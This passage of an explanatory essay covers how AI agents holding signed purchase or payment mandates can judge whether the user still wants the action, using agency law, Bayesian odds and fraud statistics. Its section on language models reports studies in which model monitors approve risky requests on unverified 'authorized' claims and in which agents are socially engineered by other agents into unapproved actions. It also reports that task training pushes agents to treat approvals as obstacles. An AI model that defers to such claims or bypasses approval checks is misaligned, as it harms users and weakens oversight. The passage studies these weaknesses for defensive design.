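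Under section 3.10, the principal (the person for whom the agent acts) can revoke the agent's authority at any time, even after promising not to. The revocation takes effect once the agent has notice of it. Under section 3.07, the principal's death also ends the agent's authority, but again only once the agent has notice. Under the harsher traditional rule, authority ended at the moment of death, and an agent who kept acting without knowing of the death could be liable for acting without authority.

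Loss of capacity, covered by section 3.08, is harder to date than death. Authority ends when the agent has notice that the loss is permanent or that a court has found the principal incapable. A person can prepare by signing a durable power of attorney, which lets someone else's authority continue after the loss, but Dana's camera mandate doesn't do this. If Walter's memory is failing, nobody may be able to say when his standing grocery mandate stopped reflecting his own decision.

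Section 3.09 matters most for a receiving agent. Even if nobody revokes the agent's authority, it also ends when new circumstances should reasonably lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree. If Dana forwards her agent a message saying that her nephew's grandparents have bought him a camera, a human agent in its place would lose the authority to buy one, even though the mandate has four days left and appears on no status list.

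"Notice" is also broader than knowledge. Someone has notice of a fact if they have reason to know it. If Dana sends a message that says "stop" and the agent has access to it, the agent could hardly claim that it lacked notice because it hadn't opened the message.

Under section 3.11, the end of an agent's real authority doesn't by itself end its apparent authority, which lasts until the third party can no longer reasonably believe that the agent is still acting for the principal. The shop, Harbor Photo, can't see Dana's messages, so under this rule it could keep a sale that her agent should never have made. The rule protects strangers who couldn't have known that the agent's authority had ended, but the agent may be the only one in the transaction that has read that the nephew has a camera.

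### Regret over actions the user requested

Some users object to an action minutes after requesting it. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) watched 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech give five tasks to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files and send messages. The tasks were finding a payment deadline, emailing a professor, comparing internship offers, planning two days of work and checking an assignment before submission. The documents were invented, and the email went to a test account.

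After each task, the students rated from 1 to 5 how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting. The email task scored 4.65, and the others scored between 2.40 and 2.85. Trust was lowest for the email task, at 3.10, compared with at least 3.80 for the others. Checking the assignment had higher stakes, but the agent only gave an answer that the student could verify. The email had already gone to someone else and couldn't be taken back.

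OpenClaw sent the email without showing it first, and all 20 students named the missing confirmation step as the riskiest part of the task. Most thought the email itself was adequate or good. One student had told the agent to send the email once it was written but still objected, because "I could have wanted it to include or exclude some particular context." Pochampally and colleagues call this delegation regret, which is regret that the agent acted without approval rather than that it acted badly.

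The study is small, everyone did the tasks in the same order, and the strongest result is partly a reaction to one program that sent emails without a preview. The study also didn't measure how wishes change over days or weeks. The students wanted to check the email before it was sent, but many would presumably have sent it unchanged.

The study suggests that people may give an instruction expecting to have another say before the process ends. An open mandate deliberately removes that chance. This matters little when the purchase is a camera from a shop that accepts returns. When the action is buying a nonrefundable ticket or writing to Dana's employer, her approval from last week gives the receiving agent weaker evidence that she would approve the final step today.

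### Silence as evidence

Dana signed four days ago and hasn't canceled. How strongly this suggests that she still wants the action depends on how likely she would have been to cancel if she had changed her mind.

In the invented example above, 140 of 1,000 users with 30-day mandates no longer want the purchase. If 90% of those 140 cancel and the agent learns of it, 14 unwanted mandates remain among 874 silent users, or 1.6%. If only 10% cancel, 126 remain among 986, or about 13%, so the agent's estimate that a silent user no longer wants the purchase barely falls from the original 14%.

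A user belongs in the first group only if she knows the mandate is still live, she can cancel it easily, and her cancellation reaches the agent. Someone who has forgotten a subscription doesn't meet the first condition, and may be charged for a year for an app she stopped using. If Dana has to search through three menus to cancel a $47 purchase, she may let it arrive and send it back instead.

A reminder can make silence more informative. Suppose the app sends "Still looking for your camera until Sunday", with a button to stop. If Dana opens the message and doesn't press the button, the agent has some evidence that she still wants the camera, but an unread message provides almost none. Daily reminders would soon stop working, because people learn to swipe them away.

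None of these checks work for someone who can't answer freely. If Walter doesn't reply, it may be because his carer has the tablet, and a user who has died won't reply either.

### People who bind themselves in advance

So far, the user's latest wish has counted for more than an earlier one. Some people want an earlier instruction to override a later one. Odysseus had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering toward them, and he ordered them to tighten the ropes if he begged for release. If the crew had followed his latest instruction, they would have drowned with him.

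Ordinary people also make such arrangements. *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), by the economists Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin, describes an experiment in which a bank in the Philippines offered 710 customers an account that locked their savings until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. The account paid no extra interest, but 202 customers accepted, so the lock itself must have been part of the attraction.

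Suppose Dana tells her agent, "Move $100 into savings every payday, and ignore me if I try to stop it." On the third payday she tries to stop it. Her earlier instruction is some evidence that this is the passing impulse she predicted, and she may be grateful next month if the agent goes ahead.

Still, the agent shouldn't treat the old mandate as authorization for the transfer. Dana has withdrawn her permission, and authorization in the full sense requires that her permission still be in force. The legal result is similar, since under section 3.10 a promise not to revoke doesn't normally prevent revocation. The exceptions are mainly cases where the authority protects someone else's interest, such as a lender's. The agent also can't tell whether Dana is having a weak moment or has a good reason to revoke, such as needing the $100 for rent.

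A scammer or a controlling partner would add a clause to the mandate requiring the agent to ignore cancellations. If agents honored such clauses, a victim could not cancel even after escaping the pressure to sign.

Two kinds of self-binding avoid most of these problems. Dana can forbid the agent to act in certain cases, such as buying anything after midnight, whatever she says at the time. The agent then spends nothing against her wishes, and she can still make the purchase herself. She can also choose a delay, so that a request to lift a restriction takes effect the next day. That gives an impulse time to pass without binding her permanently. A delay on stopping a payment is much riskier, because the money may be gone before the delay ends.

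### Signs that the wish has lasted or lapsed

A receiving agent can often tell how old a mandate is and what has happened since, using only the mandate, its receipts and the messages that Dana has already shared with it. These should move its confidence that she still wants the action as follows:

- Age lowers it, slowly for a lasting need and quickly for a passing one. A week matters little for a replacement water filter and a lot for tonight's dinner.
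- A recent remark from Dana that takes the purchase for granted, such as "any luck with the camera?", raises it sharply. The agent can then count the mandate's age from the remark instead of from the signature.
- A sign that the need has gone lowers it sharply. This could be a receipt for a similar camera from another shop, or a canceled trip for which she wanted it. If she might want two, the effect is smaller.
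- A stored receipt for a successful purchase lowers it almost to zero for a second one, unless the mandate allows repeats. After an interrupted attempt with no receipt, confidence should stay low until the shop confirms that no order exists.
- A status list that shows the mandate as revoked ends the authorization. One that shows it as valid raises confidence only a little, and less if the copy is hours old.
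- A message from another agent that Dana has canceled lowers it considerably, even without a signature. The message could be false or garbled, but a cancellation that has traveled through several agents may well arrive in this form.
- Silence raises it clearly if Dana opened a recent reminder with a working cancel button. Otherwise it leaves confidence about where the mandate's age had put it.
- A long absence from all her usual apps lowers it somewhat. She is probably on vacation, but illness and death look the same from the agent's side. A relative's message that she is in the hospital or has died lowers it sharply, even before anyone has confirmed it.
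- A price that reaches her target hardly changes it. She set the limit for this event, so the drop tells the agent that it may now buy, not that she has thought about the camera since Monday.

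## Estimating how likely it is that the user wants the action

To combine signs such as a mandate's age and a recent remark from Dana, the agent needs to know how much weight to give each one. It can work this out with Bayes' rule, a formula from probability theory.

### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

The rule is easiest to use with odds. If users still want nine out of ten purchases like this one, the odds that Dana wants it are 9 to 1. When the agent learns something new, it multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio:

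odds after = odds before × P(evidence | wanted) / P(evidence | not wanted)

The vertical bar means "given that". The ratio is therefore how many times more often the evidence appears when the user wants the purchase than when she doesn't.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 20% of users who still want a purchase mention it in a given week, compared with 1% of those who no longer want it. If Dana asks "any luck with the camera?", the agent multiplies the odds that she still wants it by 20, the ratio of those two figures. The odds rise from 9:1 to 180:1, and the probability from 90% to 99.4%. If more evidence arrives, the agent repeats the step, starting from the new odds. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) measures AI agents against this procedure.

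Evidence that is equally common either way has a ratio of 1 and changes nothing. The ratio of a valid signature depends on which doubt the agent is testing:

| If this is what went wrong | The signature is valid | Ratio in favor of "wanted" |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider without the key forged the mandate | practically never | enormous |
| Malware used Dana's key | nearly always | about 1 |
| Someone threatened or deceived her | nearly always | about 1 |
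| She misunderstood the terms | nearly always | about 1 |
| She has changed her mind since | always | 1 |

Some of the ratios are close to 1 rather than exactly 1 because a few bad mandates fail before anyone signs them, such as when a frightened user fumbles the approval. If malware produced a signature in only 80% of its attempts, the ratio against malware would be 1.25, which is still very weak evidence.

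### An example with 10,000 instructions

Suppose an agent provider's systems receive 10,000 instructions, each with a signature that nobody has checked yet. The numbers are again invented.

| Instructions | Before the signature check | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted by the user | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| Forged by outsiders | 60 | 0 |
| Sent by malware on the user's device | 15 | 15 |
| Approved under coercion or in a scam | 10 | 10 |
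| No longer wanted | 15 | 15 |
| **Total** | **10,000** | **9,940** |
| **Unwanted** | **100 (1%)** | **40 (0.4%)** |

Bayes' rule gives the same result. The signature is valid for all of the wanted instructions and 40% of the unwanted ones, so the likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.4 = 2.5. Multiplying the prior odds of 99 to 1 by 2.5 gives 247.5 to 1, which is the same as 9,900 to 40.

The signature check removes every forgery but none of the other problems. Before the check, a bad instruction was most likely a forgery, but one that passes is equally likely to come from malware or from a user who has changed her mind.

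The overall ratio of 2.5 depends on how many people try to forge mandates. If outsiders learn that every agent checks signatures and stop trying, the check removes nothing and its ratio falls to 1. The provider still can't drop the check, because the forgers would come back.

Now suppose 300 of the 9,940 are large payments to first-time payees, and 24 of the 40 bad instructions are among them. The risk in this group is 24 in 300, or 8%. In the rest it is 16 in 9,640, or about 0.17%. A mandate in the first group is therefore about 48 times as likely to be unwanted as one in the second, although every signature in both groups is valid.

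Large payments to new payees make up 60% of the 40 bad instructions (24) and 2.8% of the 9,900 wanted ones (276). The likelihood ratio of this sign is therefore about 21.5 against the user wanting the payment. That is strong evidence, but the user still wants 92% of these payments because bad instructions are so rare.

The table leaves out misunderstandings, which could easily outnumber the bad instructions it counts. If only 1% of the 9,900 users had misread a term that matters for the purchase, there would be 99 more bad instructions, and their total share would rise from 0.4% to 1.4%. Fraud statistics don't count these cases, and the studies of how people read permission screens suggest that the real rate may be higher than 1%.

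### Multiplying the five conditions

Call the five conditions for authorization in the full sense K (Dana used the key), T (the signed terms were the ones on her screen), U (she understood them), F (she agreed freely) and N (she has not changed her mind). If E is everything the agent knows, the chain rule of probability gives

P(K, T, U, F, N | E) = P(K | E) × P(T | K, E) × P(U | K, T, E) × P(F | K, T, U, E) × P(N | K, T, U, F, E)

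Each factor assumes that the conditions before it hold. In the original example, the signature is all the agent knows, and no user has misread anything. Of the 9,940 instructions, 9,925 came from the user rather than malware, so the first factor is 99.85%. The next two are 100%. Of the 9,925 users, 9,915 agreed freely (99.90%), and 9,900 of those still want the action (99.85%). The product is 99.6%, or 9,900 out of 9,940.

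The formula is also useful when the agent has no such table, because it shows which factor lowers the product most. If the agent puts understanding at 90% and every other factor above 99%, a better check of the signing key will hardly raise the product.

### One infected phone

The chain rule gives a wrong estimate if the agent treats the conditions as independent when one cause can break several of them. The estimate can be too high or too low.

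Suppose one phone in 1,000 carries malware that can use the key, falsify the screen and answer a confirmation prompt. An agent might rate the key, the display and the confirmation at 99.9% each and multiply them to get a 99.7% chance that all three are reliable. The correct figure is 99.9%, because all three fail on the same phone and work on the other 999.

The opposite error is far more dangerous. The agent might reason that it can be fooled only if the key, the display and the confirmation all fail, and multiply the three 1/1,000 probabilities to get one in a billion. But a single infection causes all three failures, so the real probability is one in 1,000, a million times higher.

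In the example of 10,000 instructions, the agent sends a confirmation prompt to each user's phone after the signature check, and 95% of the 9,900 who want the action say yes. The agent assumes that only 5% of the 40 unwanted instructions will get a yes, which would leave 2 unwanted instructions among 9,407 confirmed ones, or 0.02%. But the malware answers yes in all 15 of its cases, nine of the ten coerced or deceived users say yes, and one of the 15 who had changed their minds says yes out of habit. That leaves 25 unwanted instructions among 9,430 confirmed ones, or 0.27%, about 12 times the agent's estimate.

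If the prompt goes to a second device that the malware can't reach, perhaps 14 of the 15 malware cases fail. Eleven bad instructions then remain (0.12%), and nine of those come from users who are under pressure or believe a scammer.

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), which has language models forecast events by Bayes' rule, warns that simply multiplying the ratios counts dependent evidence more than once. It suggests estimating how likely each new observation is given the evidence already seen. If Dana's phone confirms the action, the agent would estimate how likely that confirmation is if malware has already signed with her key. It is very likely in that case, so it hardly counts as evidence against malware.

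Requiring several signatures has the same weakness. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines an "authority cut" as the smallest number of signers an attacker must compromise to produce a valid proof of a false claim. The cut is one if a single signature is enough, and two if any two of three people must sign. These numbers hold only if each signer controls their own credential. If Dana and her partner both sign on her tablet, an attacker who infects it can defeat a rule that requires both signatures. Bybit's signers were similarly exposed because they all depended on one web page.

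### Passing a mandate along a chain of agents

Suppose Dana's mandate to buy a camera goes from her shopping agent to a price-watching agent and then to an ordering agent, and the signature passes all three agents' checks. The second and third checks add no evidence that she still wants the camera, because the same calculation on the same data gives the same result, and the first two agents would have forwarded the mandate whether or not she still wanted it. Given the first pass, the likelihood ratio of the second and third is therefore 1.

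The signature does protect the terms in transit. In the experiments for *Signed but Not Safe* (2026), agents passed each other a list of the user's requirements. Without a signature, the checking program enforced requirements that an attacker had forged. Using a language model as the deciding check instead of signed lists led to about 20 percentage points more violations under attack. But a signature protects the list even if the list is wrong, so the paper advises developers to draw the list only from authenticated user input or to have the user confirm it before signing.

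An agent further along the chain can add evidence if it contributes information that depends on what Dana wants. It might hold the message in which she first asked for the camera, or a reply she sent yesterday. It might run a fraud check on data the other agents don't have.

A statement such as "Dana confirmed this morning" is also new evidence, but it weakens each time one agent passes it to another. Suppose the agent that talks to Dana reports a confirmation 90% of the time when she gave one and 2% of the time when she didn't. A report is then 45 times as likely if she confirmed as if she didn't. Suppose the next agent passes on every report it gets, but carelessly writes "confirmed" in 5% of the cases where it got no report. The ratio falls to about 13, and to about 8 after another agent with the same fault.

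Signing the statement prevents later agents from changing it, but doesn't make it true. *An Algebra for Assessing Trust in Certification Chains* (2017) makes a similar point about certificates, that knowing who owns a key isn't enough if the owner deliberately certifies bad keys. The receiving agent therefore needs to judge both whether the shopping agent made the statement and whether that agent makes reliable statements about Dana.

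Three agents that repeat a single confirmation should count as one source, but language models may well give the repetition extra weight. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites a finding by Schuster and colleagues that models usually prefer institutional sources to individuals and social media, but reverse this preference once a claim from a less credible source has appeared several times.

### Language models and the word "verified"

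The agent that receives a mandate is usually a language model, so how it reacts to words like "signed" and "verified" matters as much as the mathematics of the signature. Several groups tested these reactions in 2026.

Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, wrote 40 risky requests that would be acceptable with proper authorization, such as giving a contractor temporary access to a data dashboard. Eleven models acted as safety monitors and had to approve or refuse each one. Hu kept the requests the same and varied only a note about whether anyone had authorized them. These are the approval rates for five of the models:

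| Model | No note | "Authorized", marked unverified | "Authorized", no label | "Authorized", marked verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3% | 5.2% | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1% | 8.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.0% | 99.4% | 99.8% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5% | 6.0% | 98.5% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0% | 48.0% | 99.5% | 100% |

Labeling the claim "verified" made almost no difference, because the models already treated it as true without the label. Qwen2.5-3B accepted the claim even with a warning attached.

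Ordinary processing often removes the warning. When five models compressed notes for storage in an agent's memory, they dropped the "unverified" status in 36% to 90% of cases. In a full chain that included a summarizer and a memory step, three monitors approved 57% to 81% of the risky requests, compared with 5% or less when they saw the warning. But the warning didn't make them better at telling risky requests from safe ones, since they also refused 47% to 100% of the safe requests when they saw it. Telling monitors to reject unverified claims worked for some models but not others, so Hu recommends storing the verification status as structured data attached to the claim. Most of the models were small and from 2024, so a current agent may do better.

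Zhu and colleagues tested newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5, on 24 tasks. In each task, an agent read a claim that somebody had approved an action, such as a payment. The claim was true in one version of the task and false in the other, and the agent couldn't tell which version it had. When the claim was false, adding authenticated authority to it made Claude choose the action 33 to 42 percentage points more often, and Nemotron 3 Super 33 to 38 points more often. The increases were similar when the claim was true.

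In this experiment, authentication made the models more willing to act but no better at spotting false claims. This isn't necessarily overconfidence, because an authenticated approver in a real company usually tells the truth, and relying on one is sensible. In the experiment, however, authenticated claims were false half the time by design, so authentication was no evidence that a claim was true.

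A second study by the same team, with 60 tasks and three models, had different results. In this study, the claim came with a verified identity but no delegated authority. When the claim was false, Claude never took the action, with or without the verified identity, and Llama 4 Maverick took it 98.3% of the time in both cases. Adding the verified identity lowered Nemotron's rate from 50% to 0%. The three models therefore share no bias toward verified claims that a developer could correct with one adjustment.

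When the proof of authorization was invalid, Nemotron and Llama still requested the action in more than half of the trials, compared with 0.8% for GPT-5.4 and none for Claude. Fixed code then checked the proofs and blocked all of these requests. This check stops invalid proofs, but a valid proof of a false claim still passes.

A cue can have a large effect on an agent even when it carries no information about what the user wants. *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B, a small model, in 1,260 episodes. In some of them, the model had agreed to help another agent with a document, and that agent later asked for something the user hadn't authorized. When the other agent also argued that the model had "already agreed", the model went along with the request 96.7% of the time, compared with 43.3% when the agreement and request were the same but the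 argument was missing. The argument's likelihood ratio was 1, since nothing about the user's permission had changed. A seller may make the same argument to an agent with an open mandate, claiming that Dana's approval of an earlier purchase covers this one too.

Credentials also affect how models treat disagreement. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models went along with a wrong majority 13.3% of the time, and 23.5% of the time when the majority's members had a safety credential. When one dissenter without the credential gave the right answer, conformity rose to 35.8%. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) found that a coordinating agent acted on a risky response in 72.0% of cases on average, even when another agent contradicted it. Attesting the agents' identities made the risky agent more credible, and hiding identity cues was the most consistent defense. This suggests that once a mandate's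 signature has been verified, the model should be shown the terms without a reassuring badge.

With ordinary evidence, models may have the opposite fault and change their estimates too little. All the models tested in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) seemed to do this, though larger models followed Bayes' rule more consistently. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that the updates get worse over long interactions. Code should therefore do the multiplying, while the model can supply judgments such as how typical a sudden change of address is of a scam. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* hides the running probability from the model while it makes such judgments, so that the current estimate doesn't influence them.

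### Where base rates could come from

The example used an arbitrary rate of 100 bad instructions in 10,000. A real agent needs a base rate, meaning how common bad instructions are among similar cases, and payment statistics are the obvious source.

Open banking in the UK is a fairly close match for payments by agents, because another company starts the payment from the customer's bank account. *Open Banking Payments & Fraud Monitor* (Delesalle and Davey, 2026) reports that about one in 6,000 open banking payments was fraudulent in 2025, compared with about one in 2,500 payments across the wider industry. In the first quarter of 2026, the open banking rate was 0.024% (about one in 4,200). At that rate, two or three of the 9,940 instructions in the example would be fraudulent, rather than 25.

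The rate also depends on the kind of payment. It was 0.026% for single payments and 0.007% for variable recurring payments, where the customer sets limits in advance. Recurring payments of this kind resemble an open mandate, but customers have long used them mainly to move money between their own accounts, which gives a thief little to gain. A provider that used the 0.007% rate for camera purchases would probably be too optimistic.

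Even good payment statistics have several problems as base rates for mandates:

- They count fraud that succeeded. According to UK Finance, banks stopped 70p of every £1 of attempted unauthorized fraud in 2025. An agent that acts before the bank's filters sees the attempts as well, which were worth more than three times the losses.
- They lag. UK Finance records a scam when somebody confirms it, and victims of investment and romance scams may take years to realize what happened.
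- They blur the causes. Delesalle and Davey describe fake refunds, in which a customer follows a link to receive money and unknowingly approves a payment out of her account. Banks find it hard to say whether she authorized it.
- They leave out changes of mind and harmless misunderstandings, since neither is a crime.

An agent also can't take likelihood ratios directly from such figures. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, shows that card payments within the European Economic Area had twice the fraud rate if they lacked strong customer authentication. For bank transfers, however, the authenticated ones had more fraud, because banks apply authentication to larger and riskier transfers and skip it for transfers between a customer's own accounts. An agent that missed this would wrongly treat a fingerprint check as a sign of fraud.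 The report also attributes 74% of transfer fraud by value in 2024 to manipulation of the payer, which authentication does little to prevent.

A provider could estimate its own base rate of unwanted purchases by picking mandates at random and asking the users afterwards whether they had wanted the purchase. It would need many answers, because even if 3,000 users reply and all say yes, the true rate could still be as high as 0.1% at the usual 95% confidence level. The survey would also miss users who still believe a scammer, since they will say they wanted the purchase. Dana's own history gives a much less precise estimate. If all 20 of her earlier mandates were fine, that alone can't rule out a rate of 14%.

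### Criminals who learn the signs

A likelihood ratio for fraud depends on how criminals currently behave, so it can become outdated when they adapt. Suppose they learn that agents look closely at large payments to first-time payees, and they replace 18 of the 24 bad payments in that group with 18 small ones. The risk among large payments to new payees drops from 8% to 2.1%, while the risk among all other payments rises from 0.17% to 0.35%. There are still 40 bad instructions, but an agent that uses the old ratio now checks large payments to new payees too closely and other payments not closely enough.

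Fraud tends to move to where checks are weaker. In the UK, losses from scams that redirect a payment away from its intended recipient fell in 2025 to their lowest level in several years, after banks had introduced checks on the payee's name. Losses from all four types of scam with a dishonest payee reached record levels. In a foreword to UK Finance's report, BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, which sell fraud detection, describe a decline in malware and remote access at UK banks as criminals turned to deceiving customers. Kaspersky's figures rose in the same year, but they count attacks on phones worldwide, not fraud at banks. The EBA suspects that card criminals target payments likely to be exempt from strong authentication.

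If agents approve every purchase under $50 from a familiar shop, criminals will make more such purchases. Signs that are hard to imitate stay useful longer. A thief can easily choose a small amount but can't easily create a two-year record of Dana receiving and keeping parcels. Occasional random checks of ordinary purchases also help the provider notice when a sign has stopped working.

Nobody tries to hide a change of mind, so a ratio that a provider measured last year for a canceled trip or a similar receipt should still be roughly right.

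### When no number is defensible

Often the agent will have no base rate for a case like Dana's and no measured ratios. It can still keep track of how much it doesn't know. Jøsang (2017), in *An Algebra for Assessing Trust in Authentication Chains*, splits an opinion into belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, with

b + d + u = 1

The notation was used to judge whether a public key belongs to its supposed owner, but it works for any of the five conditions. An agent with equally strong evidence for and against Dana's understanding would write {0.5, 0.5, 0}, while one with no evidence would write {0, 0, 1}. Both might say "50%" if asked for a single number, but asking Dana one more question would help the second agent far more.

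The agent can do much the same thing more simply with a range. Suppose it believes that between 0.05% and 2% of validly signed mandates are unwanted. It then receives a mandate for an ordinary purchase from a familiar shop, and judges that such details are 0.4 times as common among unwanted mandates as among wanted ones. The risk that this mandate is unwanted is then between 0.02% and 0.8%. Even the top of that range is low enough to go ahead with buying a $47 camera that Dana can return.

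For a large transfer to a stranger, the agent might judge the details to be between 5 and 40 times as common among unwanted mandates as among wanted ones. The risk that the transfer is unwanted is then anywhere from 0.25% to 45%. Choosing a figure in the middle would hide this uncertainty. The agent needs evidence of which end of the range is closer to the truth, such as a reply from Dana through an independent channel or a record that she has dealt with this payee before.

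## Deciding whether to act, confirm, wait or decline

A 2% risk that Dana doesn't want a purchase is acceptable for a camera she can return, but far too high for a purchase that would use up her savings. The agent therefore has to consider how likely it is to be wrong, how much harm a mistake would do, and how much trouble it would be to ask her.

Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, analyzed this choice in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). His example was LookOut, a program that scanned each email a user opened and estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule something. Depending on that probability, LookOut did nothing, asked her, or opened her calendar and filled in an appointment.

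Let a be how much the user gains if the program acts when she wants it to, and b how much she loses if it acts when she doesn't. With probability p that she wants the action, acting beats doing nothing when p × a is more than (1 − p) × b. That is the case when p is above

p* = b / (a + b)

If an unwanted appointment window annoys her nine times as much as a wanted one helps, the threshold is 0.9.

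Asking the user is usually better than taking an unwanted action but worse than doing what the user wants without asking. Horvitz therefore derives two thresholds for the probability that the user wants the action. The program does nothing below the lower threshold, asks between the two, and acts above the upper one. The thresholds move with the situation. An interruption is more disruptive when the user is concentrating on something else, which makes acting harder to justify, and a missed service matters more when she is in a hurry.

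LookOut's mistakes wasted a few seconds, and its designers could assume that the user herself would answer its questions. An agent with a mandate can lose thousands of dollars, and when it asks a question, the answer may come from malware or a scammer.

### When a question is worth its cost

Let L be the loss if the agent carries out an action the user doesn't want, c the cost of asking, and d the share of bad cases that asking would catch. If the agent acts at once, the expected loss is (1 − p) × L. If it asks first, it pays c every time and still loses L in the bad cases that the question misses, so the expected cost is c + (1 − p) × (1 − d) × L. Asking is cheaper when

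(1 − p) × d × L > c

Suppose asking Dana costs her $2 in time and annoyance and catches every bad case, so d = 1. If a mistake would cost her $40, the agent should act without asking when p is above 1 − 2/40 = 0.95. If it would cost her $4,000, the threshold is 1 − 2/4,000 = 0.9995. An agent that is 98% sure should make the first purchase and ask about the second.

L is what Dana can't get back, which may be much less than the price. If Harbor Photo accepts returns, an unwanted $47 camera might cost her $10 in postage and time, and the threshold falls to 0.8. The cost of asking can be more than $2. If the sale ends in an hour and Dana is in a meeting, the agent should add to the $2 the chance of missing the camera multiplied by what the bargain is worth to her.

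The rule helps a provider decide which payments to ask about. In the earlier example, 9,640 of the validly signed instructions were ordinary payments, and 16 of them were bad. Asking about all of them costs $19,280 and prevents at most $640 in losses, if each mistake costs $40. The other 300 were large payments to first-time payees, and 24 of those were bad. Asking about these costs $600 and could prevent up to $96,000 in losses, if each mistake costs $4,000. Even if asking caught only one in ten of these bad payments, it would prevent $9,600 in losses.

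### Problems that a question doesn't catch

In the same example, a prompt sent to each user's phone stopped 15 of the 40 bad instructions. The average d is thus 0.375, but this figure is far from the truth for every kind of problem in the table. For a loss of $4,000 and a $2 question, the thresholds are:

| What may be wrong | Bad cases the prompt stopped | Act without asking above |
|---|---|---|
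| The user has changed her mind | 14 of 15 | 99.95% |
| Someone is threatening or deceiving her | 1 of 10 | 99.5% |
| Malware controls the phone that shows the prompt | 0 of 15 | Asking is never worth it |

The threshold is lower for a scam than for a change of mind because asking a question is less useful in the case of a scam, although the payment is no safer. A low d is a reason to look for a better response than asking a question.

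Suppose a caller has told Dana to move $4,000 to a "safe" account, and the agent thinks there is a 10% chance that this is a scam. If the transfer is genuine, refusing it costs her $50 in trouble. If it is a scam and the agent refuses, seven victims in ten will send the money themselves. (These figures are invented too.)

| Response | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Transfer the money at once | 0.1 × $4,000 = $400 |
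| Ask in the chat during the call (c = $2, d = 0.1) | $2 + 0.1 × 0.9 × $4,000 = $362 |
| Refuse | 0.9 × $50 + 0.1 × 0.7 × $4,000 = $325 |
| Hold the transfer for a day and call her back (c = $10, d = 0.6) | $10 + 0.1 × 0.4 × $4,000 = $170 |

Refusing protects Dana only if she doesn't then make the payment herself in her banking app. If only one victim in ten would pay after a refusal, refusing would cost $85 and be the best response. The agent can influence how likely she is to pay by telling her why it refused.

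### Wording a confirmation

A question exposes a misunderstanding only if it includes something the user didn't already believe. Showing her the same screen again does little. For example, most of the parents who retook the privacy quiz failed it again.

The agent should state the worst result of this particular purchase in plain words. If Dana mistook the buying deadline for a delivery date, the agent could write, "If I order today, the camera will arrive on Friday, but you leave on Thursday. Should I still order it?" Repeating "within seven days" wouldn't help her. For the mandate with a ceiling of $80, the agent could write, "You asked for at most $50, but the shop can charge up to $80 for the camera itself. What is the most you want to pay?" Because this question asks for a number, Dana can't answer with a reflexive yes, and the agent can compare her answer with the mandate.

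A confirmation should also be narrow. *Authorization boundaries*, a set of UT Austin course slides for people who build agents, teaches that an approval covers one exact effect in one exact state, "never a goal". It tells builders to check the conditions again at the moment of acting, because an approval can lapse before it is used. If Dana confirms the $47 camera and the total rises to $49 before the order goes out, her confirmation no longer covers the purchase, although her mandate does, and the concern that made the agent ask is unresolved again.

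AP2's direct mode already provides an approval this narrow. An agent that doubts an open mandate can send Dana the finished checkout to approve on the trusted surface instead of asking in a chat. This keeps the agent's sales talk and the seller's text out of the approval request. The approval doesn't help if the trusted surface is faulty or somebody else controls the phone.

Horvitz found that people wanted more time with a long email than with a short one before they accepted an offer of help, so LookOut waited longer when the email was long. If the user didn't answer its question, it apologized and withdrew. An agent with a mandate must also decide what to do when it gets no answer. It should not make a large transfer without one. For a small returnable purchase that Dana probably still wants, it can write "I'll order this at six unless you cancel" and include a cancel button. This takes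 less of her attention than a question because she can ignore it, but if she has changed her mind, she can stop the order only if she sees the message in time.

### Independent channels and reviewers

An independent channel is a way to reach the user that doesn't depend on the device, account or agent in doubt. If the agent suspects that Dana's phone is compromised, it could use her tablet, provided she hasn't installed the same malicious app there. It could also have someone call a number she gave the provider long before the trouble started. It must not use a number or address that came with the suspicious request.

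An independent channel protects a user much less when she is under pressure. If Dana's brother is in the room, he can listen to the call. A deceived user will confirm the payment on any device, so whoever calls her has to give her facts she can check. The useful step for Dana is to hang up and call her bank on the number on her card.

A human reviewer is worth having for large or irreversible payments because they can ask open questions and notice a strange answer. But a reviewer who sees only the mandate and the payment details has no more evidence than the agent, so someone has to talk to the user, preferably in private. In Walter's case, that means a visit from a relative or social worker without his carer in the room, and software can do little more than arrange the visit.

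A second AI system can take over some of the screening. In April 2026 OpenAI described Auto-review for Codex, its coding agent. When Codex wants to do something outside its restricted environment, a separate agent judges the request by the user's intent, the security policy and the likely effects. OpenAI separates the two because training the main agent to finish tasks creates pressure to treat an approval requirement as an obstacle. A shopping agent that has spent three days waiting for a price drop is under similar pressure, and its provider may also earn a commission. The estimate of p should therefore not come from the part of the system that is trying to complete the sale. The second agent still has only its inputs to work from, so it is a poor substitute for a call to Dana.

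If the agent suspects a threat, its wording can affect Dana's safety. Her brother may be reading the screen when a message such as "Is someone forcing you to do this?" appears. A neutral "Transfers to new accounts take a day" is safer, if it is true. Providers can make it true by applying the same delay to every large first payment. Then neither Dana nor her brother can persuade the agent to skip the delay, and she doesn't have to take the blame for it.

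### Smaller and reversible first steps

When LookOut detected that an email was about a meeting but couldn't work out the day, it displayed the whole week and left the rest to the user. Horvitz recommends this kind of "doing less" when a program is uncertain, because a small correct step still helps and leaves less to undo.

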